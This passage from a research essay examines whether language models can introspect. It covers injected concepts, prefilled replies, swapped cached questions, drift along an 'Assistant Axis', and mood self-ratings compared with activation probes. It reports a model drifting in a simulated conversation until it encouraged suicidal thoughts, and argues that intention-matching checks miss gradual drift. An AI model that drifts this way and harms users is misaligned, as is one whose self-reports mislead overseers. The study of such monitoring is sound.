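An injection at two thirds of the depth lets Opus 4.1 name the word as its thought but doesn't make it accept the word as its reply. If the model answered the question about "bread" simply by checking what it had been thinking about, the same injection should do both. This is a small clue, but the check probably reads from lower layers than the report of a thought does.

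A similar test on another model did not reproduce the effect. Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Did I See It or Think It?*, showed Gemma-3-27B a picture, asked for the main object, and prefilled the answer with either the correct object or an unrelated one. Gemma accepted the correct word as its intended answer in 97 percent of trials and rejected the unrelated word in 99 percent. Injecting the unrelated concept before the prefilled word, or into the image positions, raised acceptance of the unrelated word to at most 1.3 percent.

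The task may explain the difference. The model can check its answer about a picture of a dog by looking at the picture again, but there is no right word to think of when reading about a painting. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues say their results are consistent with the model checking its answer against the image, though they don't claim to know which internal evidence it used. For the injections before the word, they tried only two language-model layers, at 47 and 60 percent of the depth, so they could have missed a narrow range of layers in between.

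### Concordance heads

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers yes-or-no questions. The model says yes when asked whether a banana is yellow and no when asked whether it is red. They found concordance heads, which attend from the colour to "banana" when the two fit together, and discordance heads, which do so when they don't.

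To test this, the researchers weakened a "yellow" feature and strengthened a "red" one in these heads' queries, without changing the text. The concordance heads then attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more to it, and the answer changed from yes to no. Scaling a single head's output could change the answer. The same heads appeared to distinguish "18+5=23" from "18+6=23".

In Lindsey's proposal, the query carries the word that appears in the reply, and the key carries the word the model had been about to say. Suppose each word has its own direction, at right angles to the others, and the query and key matrices together preserve these directions. If both words are "bread", each with a strength of 2, the dot product of query and key is 4, and if one is "bread" and the other "piano", it is 0. A high score would lead the model to say it meant the word. A discordance head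 would reverse the sign, so the match would score -4 and the mismatch would still score 0.

Lindsey proposes this mechanism but did not test it. The earlier work also fits a simpler explanation. Kamath and colleagues expected the model to work out that bananas are yellow and then compare "yellow" with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence that it did. The keys carried features of "banana" rather than a computed answer. In the prefill experiment, such a head could check directly whether "bread" fits the sentence, without any stored intention, and adding the bread vector to the sentence would make "bread" fit.

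The name also calls for caution. In *HeadVis* (2026), Luger, Kamath and colleagues report that a head's behaviour on ordinary text rarely matches what a narrow task suggests. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 185 sentences that each list five cities as belonging to one country, although one city is foreign. In 98 percent of them, one head attended from the country more strongly to the foreign city than to any of the others. The pattern was much less clear on ordinary text, so the head may not be a general detector of things that don't belong. Similarly, heads that check facts about bananas may do something else, or nothing, when a model looks back at its own reply.

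### Changing the cached question after the reply

Asvin G. and Lindsey ran the closest later test in *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026), using Llama-3.1-70B and pairs of prompts of equal length, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting" and "Describe haggis and explain why you find it interesting".

The first check was whether the model settles on a topic before it starts to write. Across 50 replies to each open prompt, the chat model chose its most common topic far more often than the base model chose its own. So the chat model probably has an intention it could consult, at least about the topic.

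They then told the model there was a 50 percent chance that researchers had written the beginning of its reply. The model had to answer the question, analyse its answer and give a verdict. While it did this, the researchers replaced the cached keys and values of the user's message with those from the paired prompt. They could do this after the model had finished its answer, leaving the answer's own cache entries unchanged.

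| Cached entries for the user's message | Reply | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Think of a food" | The model's own choice | Not prefilled |
| "Think of a food" | Prefilled, about haggis | Prefilled |
| Swapped for "Describe haggis" | The model's own choice | Prefilled |
| Swapped for "Describe haggis" | Prefilled, about haggis | Not prefilled |

The result in the third row held in all eight topics for at least one timing of the swap. For the fourth row, the researchers used the five topics in which short prefills reliably raised suspicion. Before the swap, the probability of the verdict "prefilled" was between 0.56 and 0.99. After it, the probability was below 0.01 in four topics and 0.16 in the fifth, chemical elements.

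The experiments on injected thoughts lacked this crossed design. The verdict depends on whether the cached message and the reply match. An anomaly detector that only registered the swap would have responded the same way in both of the last two rows. Because a late swap still works, the model must make the comparison when asked to judge, instead of retrieving a verdict it had stored while writing.

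It is less clear what the model compares the reply with. Asvin G. and Lindsey interpret the swapped entries as a stored intention, but the entries also carry the other question. After the swap, the cache indicates that the user asked about haggis, so a reply about pizza doesn't answer the question. Checking only whether the reply fits the question would produce all four rows of the table.

To isolate the intention, a researcher would have to change the planned topic while keeping the request "Think of a food" the same. Lindsey's injection comes closer to this because it leaves the user's request unchanged. But Lindsey did not test the reverse case, where the model gives its own answer and the researcher then alters the intention behind it. A model with a comparator should then disown that answer.

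The model also wrote an analysis before giving its verdict, so the verdict may rest partly on that text. In one sample transcript, the model justified the verdict "prefilled" by calling its first sentence "a bit more poetic" than usual. Such an explanation can lead to a verdict without showing what first made the model suspicious.

Asvin G. and Lindsey found a second, silent form of recognition. Each of five chat models was more certain about the next token when reading its own replies than when reading those of the other four. An internal surprise signal seems to be part of the cause. It tracks how improbable the latest token was under the model's previous prediction, and steering the activations towards higher surprise made the model less certain about the next token. This signal resembles the prediction error in motor control, though the model may recompute the likelihood at each token.

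The stated verdict does not appear to use this signal. The researchers split the effect of the swap into the part that lay along the directions for surprise and uncertainty and the part that didn't. Adding only the first part left the verdict unchanged, while adding only the second reproduced the full effect.

*Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) reports a cleaner test, using small artificial agents that are not language models. Each agent sends a token and receives an echo of it. The researchers sometimes forced an agent to send a random token, so that the echo matched the token it had sent but not the one it had intended. The agents reacted as they did when only the echo was wrong, which means they compared the echo with their intention. The researchers could show this because they knew the intended token independently of the one sent.

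### Recognising more plausible prefills

A model can answer many questions about authorship without remembering an intention. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), models recognised every word they had generated because they could still reread it in the context. A model can easily tell that it didn't write a random word, but a convincing prefill in its own turn is harder to detect because its position suggests that the model wrote it.

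Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this with everyday preferences, such as indie games or blockbusters. From 1,527 questions, they kept those that a model answered the same way in seven rewordings. They then inserted text favouring the other option into the model's reasoning, the opening of its answer, or a complete earlier reply. Afterwards, they asked the model whether it had written all of its earlier text.

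Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9 and 35 percent of these prefills, depending on where the text was, and raised no false alarms. With the prompts that produced the most detections, it detected 95 percent of the prefills in its reasoning. Models often returned to their usual preference without flagging the prefill as foreign. Opus 4.5 did this in 28 percent of trials when the prefill was a complete earlier reply and in 12 percent when it was the opening of an answer. It flagged the prefill but kept the inserted preference in 4 percent of trials with a complete reply and 28 percent with an opening.

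A model can return to its usual preference without a record of an earlier intention, because it can answer the question again. Detection depended more on style. When another model reworded the inserted reasoning, Anthropic's models became much better at detecting it but not consistently more likely to resist it. When the inserted text imitated the tested model's own replies, detection fell. In one set of transcripts, Opus 4.5 cited hidden formatting tags that the test software had added by mistake.

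In a further test with 14 models, Wang and colleagues replaced single assistant turns in ordinary conversations. Opus 4.6 did best, with a score of 0.80, meaning it would rate a replaced turn as more suspicious than an original one about 80 percent of the time. When the researchers only asked the models to continue the conversation, the models almost never mentioned a replaced turn, and only Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever did.

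On programming tasks, Gemini and GPT-5.2 were also more likely to claim a transcript as their own if the attempt had succeeded. Participants in Schreiner and colleagues' study likewise felt more responsible when the screen showed a hit.

Wang and colleagues studied only behaviour, so a stored intention may have contributed to some detections. But their results don't require one, because a model can judge a reply's style, formatting and success from the text, and can also use the text to answer the question again.

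### Why a drifting assistant would pass the check

Matching a reply to an earlier intention is the closest published case to a comparator for the question at turn 20. If the stored-intention account is right, the model compares a trace of an earlier state with a representation of the actual reply, and its report depends on whether they match. The earlier state was the model's own prediction, whereas the cache experiments used a concept that researchers had added.

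This check compares an intention with the reply that followed it, usually within the same turn, so it misses drift, which changes both. In the sleeping-pill conversation, the assistant intends to refuse at turn 2 and refuses. At turn 19 it intends to name a dose and names one. The intention matches the reply both times, so even a perfect check would find nothing wrong, although the caution score has fallen from 3 to 1.

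A concordance head is also better at recognising content than at measuring amounts. "Bread" and "piano" can lie in different directions, so a query-key product separates them easily. High and low caution lie along the same direction, so the head would detect caution in both places but not show whether it had risen or fallen.

A question about the old reply could reveal the drift. Suppose the user asks at turn 20 whether the assistant meant to refuse at turn 2. An assistant that consults its stored intention should say yes, because the refusal matches what it was about to say then. An assistant that recomputes its choice under the influence of the later, looser turns might call the refusal a mistake. That mismatch would give it a sign that something had changed, even though it never consulted its earlier state.

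## Self-ratings in conversations where the state drifts without intervention

A model's activations can drift in an ordinary conversation, without an injection, a prefill or a change of weights. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues measured this drift in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B in *The Assistant Axis* (2026). They had each model play 275 roles, such as an editor, a jester or a ghost, and averaged its residual stream over the tokens of its replies. They then subtracted the average for the roles from the average for the model's normal replies to get a direction, the Assistant Axis. A low score on this axis means the reply came from a state unlike the assistant's usual one.

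The researchers then ran conversations of up to 15 turns, 100 for each of four kinds of topic, with another model playing the user. The score stayed in its normal range when the topic was coding or writing. It fell much lower in all three models during therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. In one conversation with a simulated distressed user, Llama drifted until it encouraged suicidal thoughts. When the researchers repeated the same user messages but kept the score from falling below a set level, Llama suggested contact with other people instead.

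The user's most recent message mattered most, although "drift" suggests something that builds up over many turns. Its content predicted 53 to 77 percent of the variance in the score of the next reply, but only 10 percent in the change from the previous reply. The messages that pushed the score down included demands that the model reflect on its own processes. The question at turn 20 is a mild example, so it could change the state it asks about.

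### Rating a mood from 0 to 9

Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Quantitative Introspection in Language Models*, tested whether a model's ratings of its own mood follow changes in its activations, and concluded in the first version of the paper that they do. Llama-3.2-3B held 40 ten-turn conversations on everyday topics with a simulated user. At each turn, the researchers asked the model to rate its state, such as how happy it was "right now", from 0 to 9. They added each question to a copy of the conversation, so the model never saw its earlier ratings.

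The model tended to give the same digit at every turn, so the researchers used the probabilities of all ten digits:

$$r = \sum_{i=0}^{9} i\, p(i)$$

If the model gives "6" a probability of 0.7 and "7" a probability of 0.3, its rating is the weighted average, 6.3. These ratings were compared with four probes, for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity, built from replies the model wrote under opposite instructions, such as to be happy or to be sad. The correlation between the rating and the probe score over the previous reply ranged from 0.40 for focus to 0.76 for interest.

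The revised version, from October 2026, nearly reaches the opposite conclusion. It covers eight Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, and 100 ten-turn conversations for each model. The table shows averages over the eight models. The last two columns show how many standard deviations the rating rises for each one-standard-deviation rise in the probe score, after the researchers removed the average trend over turns.

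| Mood | Rating, turn 1 to 10 | Probe score, turn 1 to 10 | Link to score before the question | Link to score after the question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wellbeing | +0.70 points | −0.63 SD | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Interest | +0.86 points | −0.51 SD | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| Focus | +0.46 points | −0.33 SD | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Impulsivity | +0.30 points | +0.64 SD | 0.03 | 0.09 |

All four self-ratings rose, while the probe scores for wellbeing, interest and focus fell. Someone who compared the model's happiness ratings at turns 1 and 10 would conclude that it had become happier, although its probe score had moved towards sadness.

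The probes are also open to doubt. Llama 3B's scores for interest and focus rose over the conversation in the first version but fell in the revised version, which uses more conversations and a different formula for the probes. Either difference could have reversed the result. Much of the change in scores also happens between the first two turns. From turn 2 onwards, wellbeing falls by only 0.17 standard deviations, and focus no longer changes reliably.

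Martorell and Bianchi checked that the probes respond to mood. When they told a model to reply in the happiest way possible, the reply scored higher on wellbeing than one written in the saddest way possible. Equivalent tests worked for all four moods in all eight models, although the result for interest in Qwen was weak. The probes can therefore tell strongly expressed moods apart, but it is less certain that they measure small drifts correctly.

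### How the question changes the state

Eight models and four moods give 32 pairs. The probe score over the previous reply had a positive and significant association with the rating in 13 pairs, where it explained an average of 2.0 percent of the variance in the rating. The score at the token where the model begins its answer had such an association in 19 pairs, where it explained an average of 13.6 percent. The gap remains across all 32 pairs, where the averages were 1.0 and 8.4 percent.

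To measure the effect of the question itself, the researchers compared scores at the token where the model begins to answer the rating question with scores at the token where it begins its next reply if the conversation continues without the question. The scores differed by a median of 3.1 standard deviations. On average, the question made the models' states look less happy, less interested, less focused and more impulsive.

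Asking how long the last reply was lowered the interest score by 5.23 standard deviations, almost as much as asking about interest did (5.27). The shift therefore has little to do with asking about feelings. It plausibly occurred because the model had to answer every question with a bare number. To build the interest probe, the researchers had told the model to act bored and keep its replies minimal, so the probe may register the state just before a one-digit answer as boredom.

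The subject of the question still matters for the rating. The happiness rating correlated with the wellbeing score at 0.33 when the score was measured after the happiness question, but at only 0.07 when it was measured after the question about length. So the rating depends on a state that the happiness question helped to produce.

The rating question also removes most of the differences between conversations. Scores at the start of one ordinary reply had a correlation of 0.41 to 0.58 with scores at the start of the next, depending on the mood. Scores at the start of the answer to the rating question had a correlation of 0.00 to 0.17 with scores at the start of the next ordinary reply.

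### Steering before and after the question

Martorell and Bianchi also steered the models along each probe's direction. When they did this throughout the conversation, including during the question and the answer, the rating moved in the expected direction in 25 of the 32 pairs. The average change was 2.1 points for wellbeing and about 1 point for each of the other moods.

A further experiment on Llama 3B steered only part of the text at a time. The table shows how many points the rating changed between steering towards the low end of a mood and steering towards the high end.

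| Mood | Everything | Conversation only | Last reply only | Question and answer only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wellbeing | 0.46 | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.47 |
| Interest | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.64 |
| Focus | 2.75 | 0.81 | 0.05 | 1.86 |
| Impulsivity | 1.54 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 1.36 |

Steering the conversation moved the probe score over the last reply by 9 to 16 standard deviations, far more than natural drift does. The altered keys and values were in the cache when the model answered, yet only the focus rating changed noticeably. Steering only the question and the answer had most of the effect of steering everything.

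Part of that effect may come from disturbing the model in any direction, not just along the probe. In Llama 3B, steering along the probes for interest, focus and impulsivity changed the matching ratings more than any of 20 random directions did, but 7 of the 20 changed the wellbeing rating more than the wellbeing probe did. In Llama 1B, only the wellbeing probe changed its rating more than every random direction did.

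These results may be compatible with the cache experiments, even though a concept injected in an earlier turn changed the answer there. The prompt in those experiments was about the earlier message, while the rating question is about "right now", so a model may answer correctly without using its last reply. The model in the cache experiments was also about ten times larger.

To remove this mismatch, Martorell and Bianchi asked how happy the model had felt "while writing your last response", and asked similar questions about the other moods. The association between the rating and the probe score over that reply rose from 0.03 to 0.08 for interest and from 0.03 to 0.07 for both focus and impulsivity. For wellbeing it was 0.11, about the same as with the original question. Even an association of 0.11 accounts for only about 1 percent of the variance. They steered the model using the question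 about "right now", so it is unknown whether a strong change during the last reply would affect the retrospective rating.

A state can also influence a model's behaviour without the model reporting it. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), injected pain states changed what the model did, but in all tests except one the model reported them no more often than in matched controls. In the remaining test, it reported them 2.2 percentage points more often.

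Confidence may work differently from mood. Martorell and Bianchi cite 2026 work by Kumaran and colleagues, who found that a model represents its confidence while it writes an answer and keeps that representation until someone asks about it. A model can therefore store some information about its earlier processing and report it later, but the mood ratings give little evidence that it stores its mood this way.

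### What the ratings may reflect instead

If a model rated its focus by reading its own state, the rating should follow the focus probe more closely than the other three probes. After the question, a rating's own probe had the strongest association in 9 of the 32 pairs, and chance would give 8. In Llama 3B, the focus rating had an association of 0.67 with the wellbeing probe, 0.43 with the interest probe and 0.03 with the focus probe.

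The ratings also correlate with each other more than the probe scores do. Ratings of interest and focus had a correlation of 0.44, while the probe scores for the same two states over the previous reply were unrelated. One explanation is that the model bases each rating on a general impression of how the conversation is going.

The model could get such an impression from the text. Martorell and Bianchi also asked the models to rate how happy, interested, focused or impulsive the assistant and the user seemed in the conversation. The models' self-ratings had an association of 0.31 to 0.44 with their ratings of the assistant and 0.27 to 0.38 with their ratings of the user. For focus, the self-rating was closer to the rating of the user.

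The association between a model's self-rating and its state before the question did not grow reliably with model size in either the Llama or the Gemma family. The largest model had 27 billion parameters, so this result may not hold for much more capable models.

### Which "now" to compare

The toy comparator takes the past score from turn 2 and the present score from the position where the model answers. Suppose that caution stays at 3 until the user's question lowers it to 1 at the answering position. The neuron then outputs $3 - 1 - 1 = 1$, and the assistant reports that it has become less cautious, even though only the question changed its state.

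The probe score at the answering position lacks most of the information about the state before the question. Its correlation with the score that the next ordinary reply would have started with is 0.17, so it accounts for about 3 percent of the variation in that score. Between two ordinary replies, the figure is 17 to 34 percent. This loss is harder to correct than a uniform drop in scores, which training could handle with a higher threshold.

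It is still in the cache, at the tokens of turn 19. An accurate comparator would use two heads in the same layer, one that copies the score of 3 from turn 2 along the direction $w$ and another that copies the score of 1 from turn 19 along a further unused direction $z$. The neuron would then compute

$$n = \max(0,\; h \cdot w - h \cdot z - 1) = 3 - 1 - 1 = 1$$

The question cannot change either score, because both are already in the cache. Both scores also come from the assistant's ordinary replies, so a format mismatch is less likely. However, the model has to find two earlier stretches of text instead of one and treat turn 19 as "now", although it is already processing turn 20.

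A user could ask for a rating at both turns so that the question disturbs both states in a similar way, but the model could then reread the first rating in the transcript.

The wording of a question can matter as much as its subject. *fable and mythos model welfare*, a commentary posted on the forum LessWrong, reports that Anthropic's emotion probes showed more joy and less sadness in Claude Mythos 5 when a question opened with a greeting from the company's model welfare team. In the small models, by contrast, rating questions lowered the wellbeing score. The direction of the shift may therefore depend on the model and the prompt.

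### When the text changes along with the state

In natural drift, an assistant's words and activations change together. An assistant that correctly says it has become less cautious could therefore have compared the scores or reread its replies.

In the study of the Assistant Axis, Lu and colleagues used a small text-embedding model, which turns a message into a list of numbers that represent its meaning. From a single user message, and without access to the other model's activations, they could predict more than half of the variance in the next reply's score. An outside reader with the whole transcript could estimate the scores at turn 2 and turn 19 and subtract them to estimate the change.

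The user's style also provides evidence about the model's state. *White-Box Monitoring for Personality Mirroring in Conversational AI* projected the activations of Gemma 2 27B onto personality directions in 2,940 simulated conversations. The activations shifted to match the user's personality, for example when the user was ironic or diplomatic. Anyone who notices that the user has become more ironic can therefore guess how the model's state has changed.

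In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) detected drift from text alone, without using the models' activations. They had models debate controversial topics for 20 turns, turned each reply into a list of 384 numbers with an embedding model, and tracked how these numbers changed. When a model debated a copy of itself, its replies moved towards a region typical of that model. Final replies from different models were further apart than final replies from the same model.

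Removing the text before asking does not solve the problem. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) includes a version of this for injected changes, in which the model reports on its state after the researchers remove the task and the model's output from the context. In natural drift, this would remove the comparator's evidence along with the reader's. A researcher would therefore still need replies that read alike but come from different states, or edits such as those in the two-by-two design.

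### Asking directly about change

A model asked whether its state has changed since an earlier turn of a naturally drifting conversation might compare the two states, or it might infer the change from the text. No published study appears to have asked this in a way that distinguishes the two. In most studies of drift, the researchers make the comparison themselves. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025), for example, measures a belief shift as the difference between a model's answers to the same question with and without the preceding context.

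*ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models from ten organisations on long coding sessions. At various points, the researchers asked each model fixed questions about itself, and another model scored the answers against those from a control with filler text. They found drift in several model families, although coding had kept models stable in the Assistant Axis study, which used shorter conversations. A model's answers in this test can show that it has drifted even if it has not detected the drift.

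*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) does ask about change. A model plays the author of a forum post, reads a reply and judges whether the reply has changed its view. In a second prompt, the model judges as an outside observer whether the reply would have changed the author's view. The observer's judgment could serve as a control, but the prompt supplies the earlier view, so the model can answer both versions from the text.

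*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) tests whether models notice a false claim about their own past. Fifteen models each chose between two responses, and the user then congratulated each model on preferring the one it had rejected. The original choice stayed in the context, so the model could correct the user by rereading it. Even consistent corrections would therefore not show that the model had consulted the state in which it made the choice.

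Anthropic says that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave its sentiment similar ratings to those of other recent models in automated interviews. Its report on Claude Mythos Preview lists interviews and emotion probes as separate methods for assessing the model's welfare. A model can rate its present sentiment without comparing it to an earlier state, and the results from smaller models suggest checking such ratings against probe scores from before the question.
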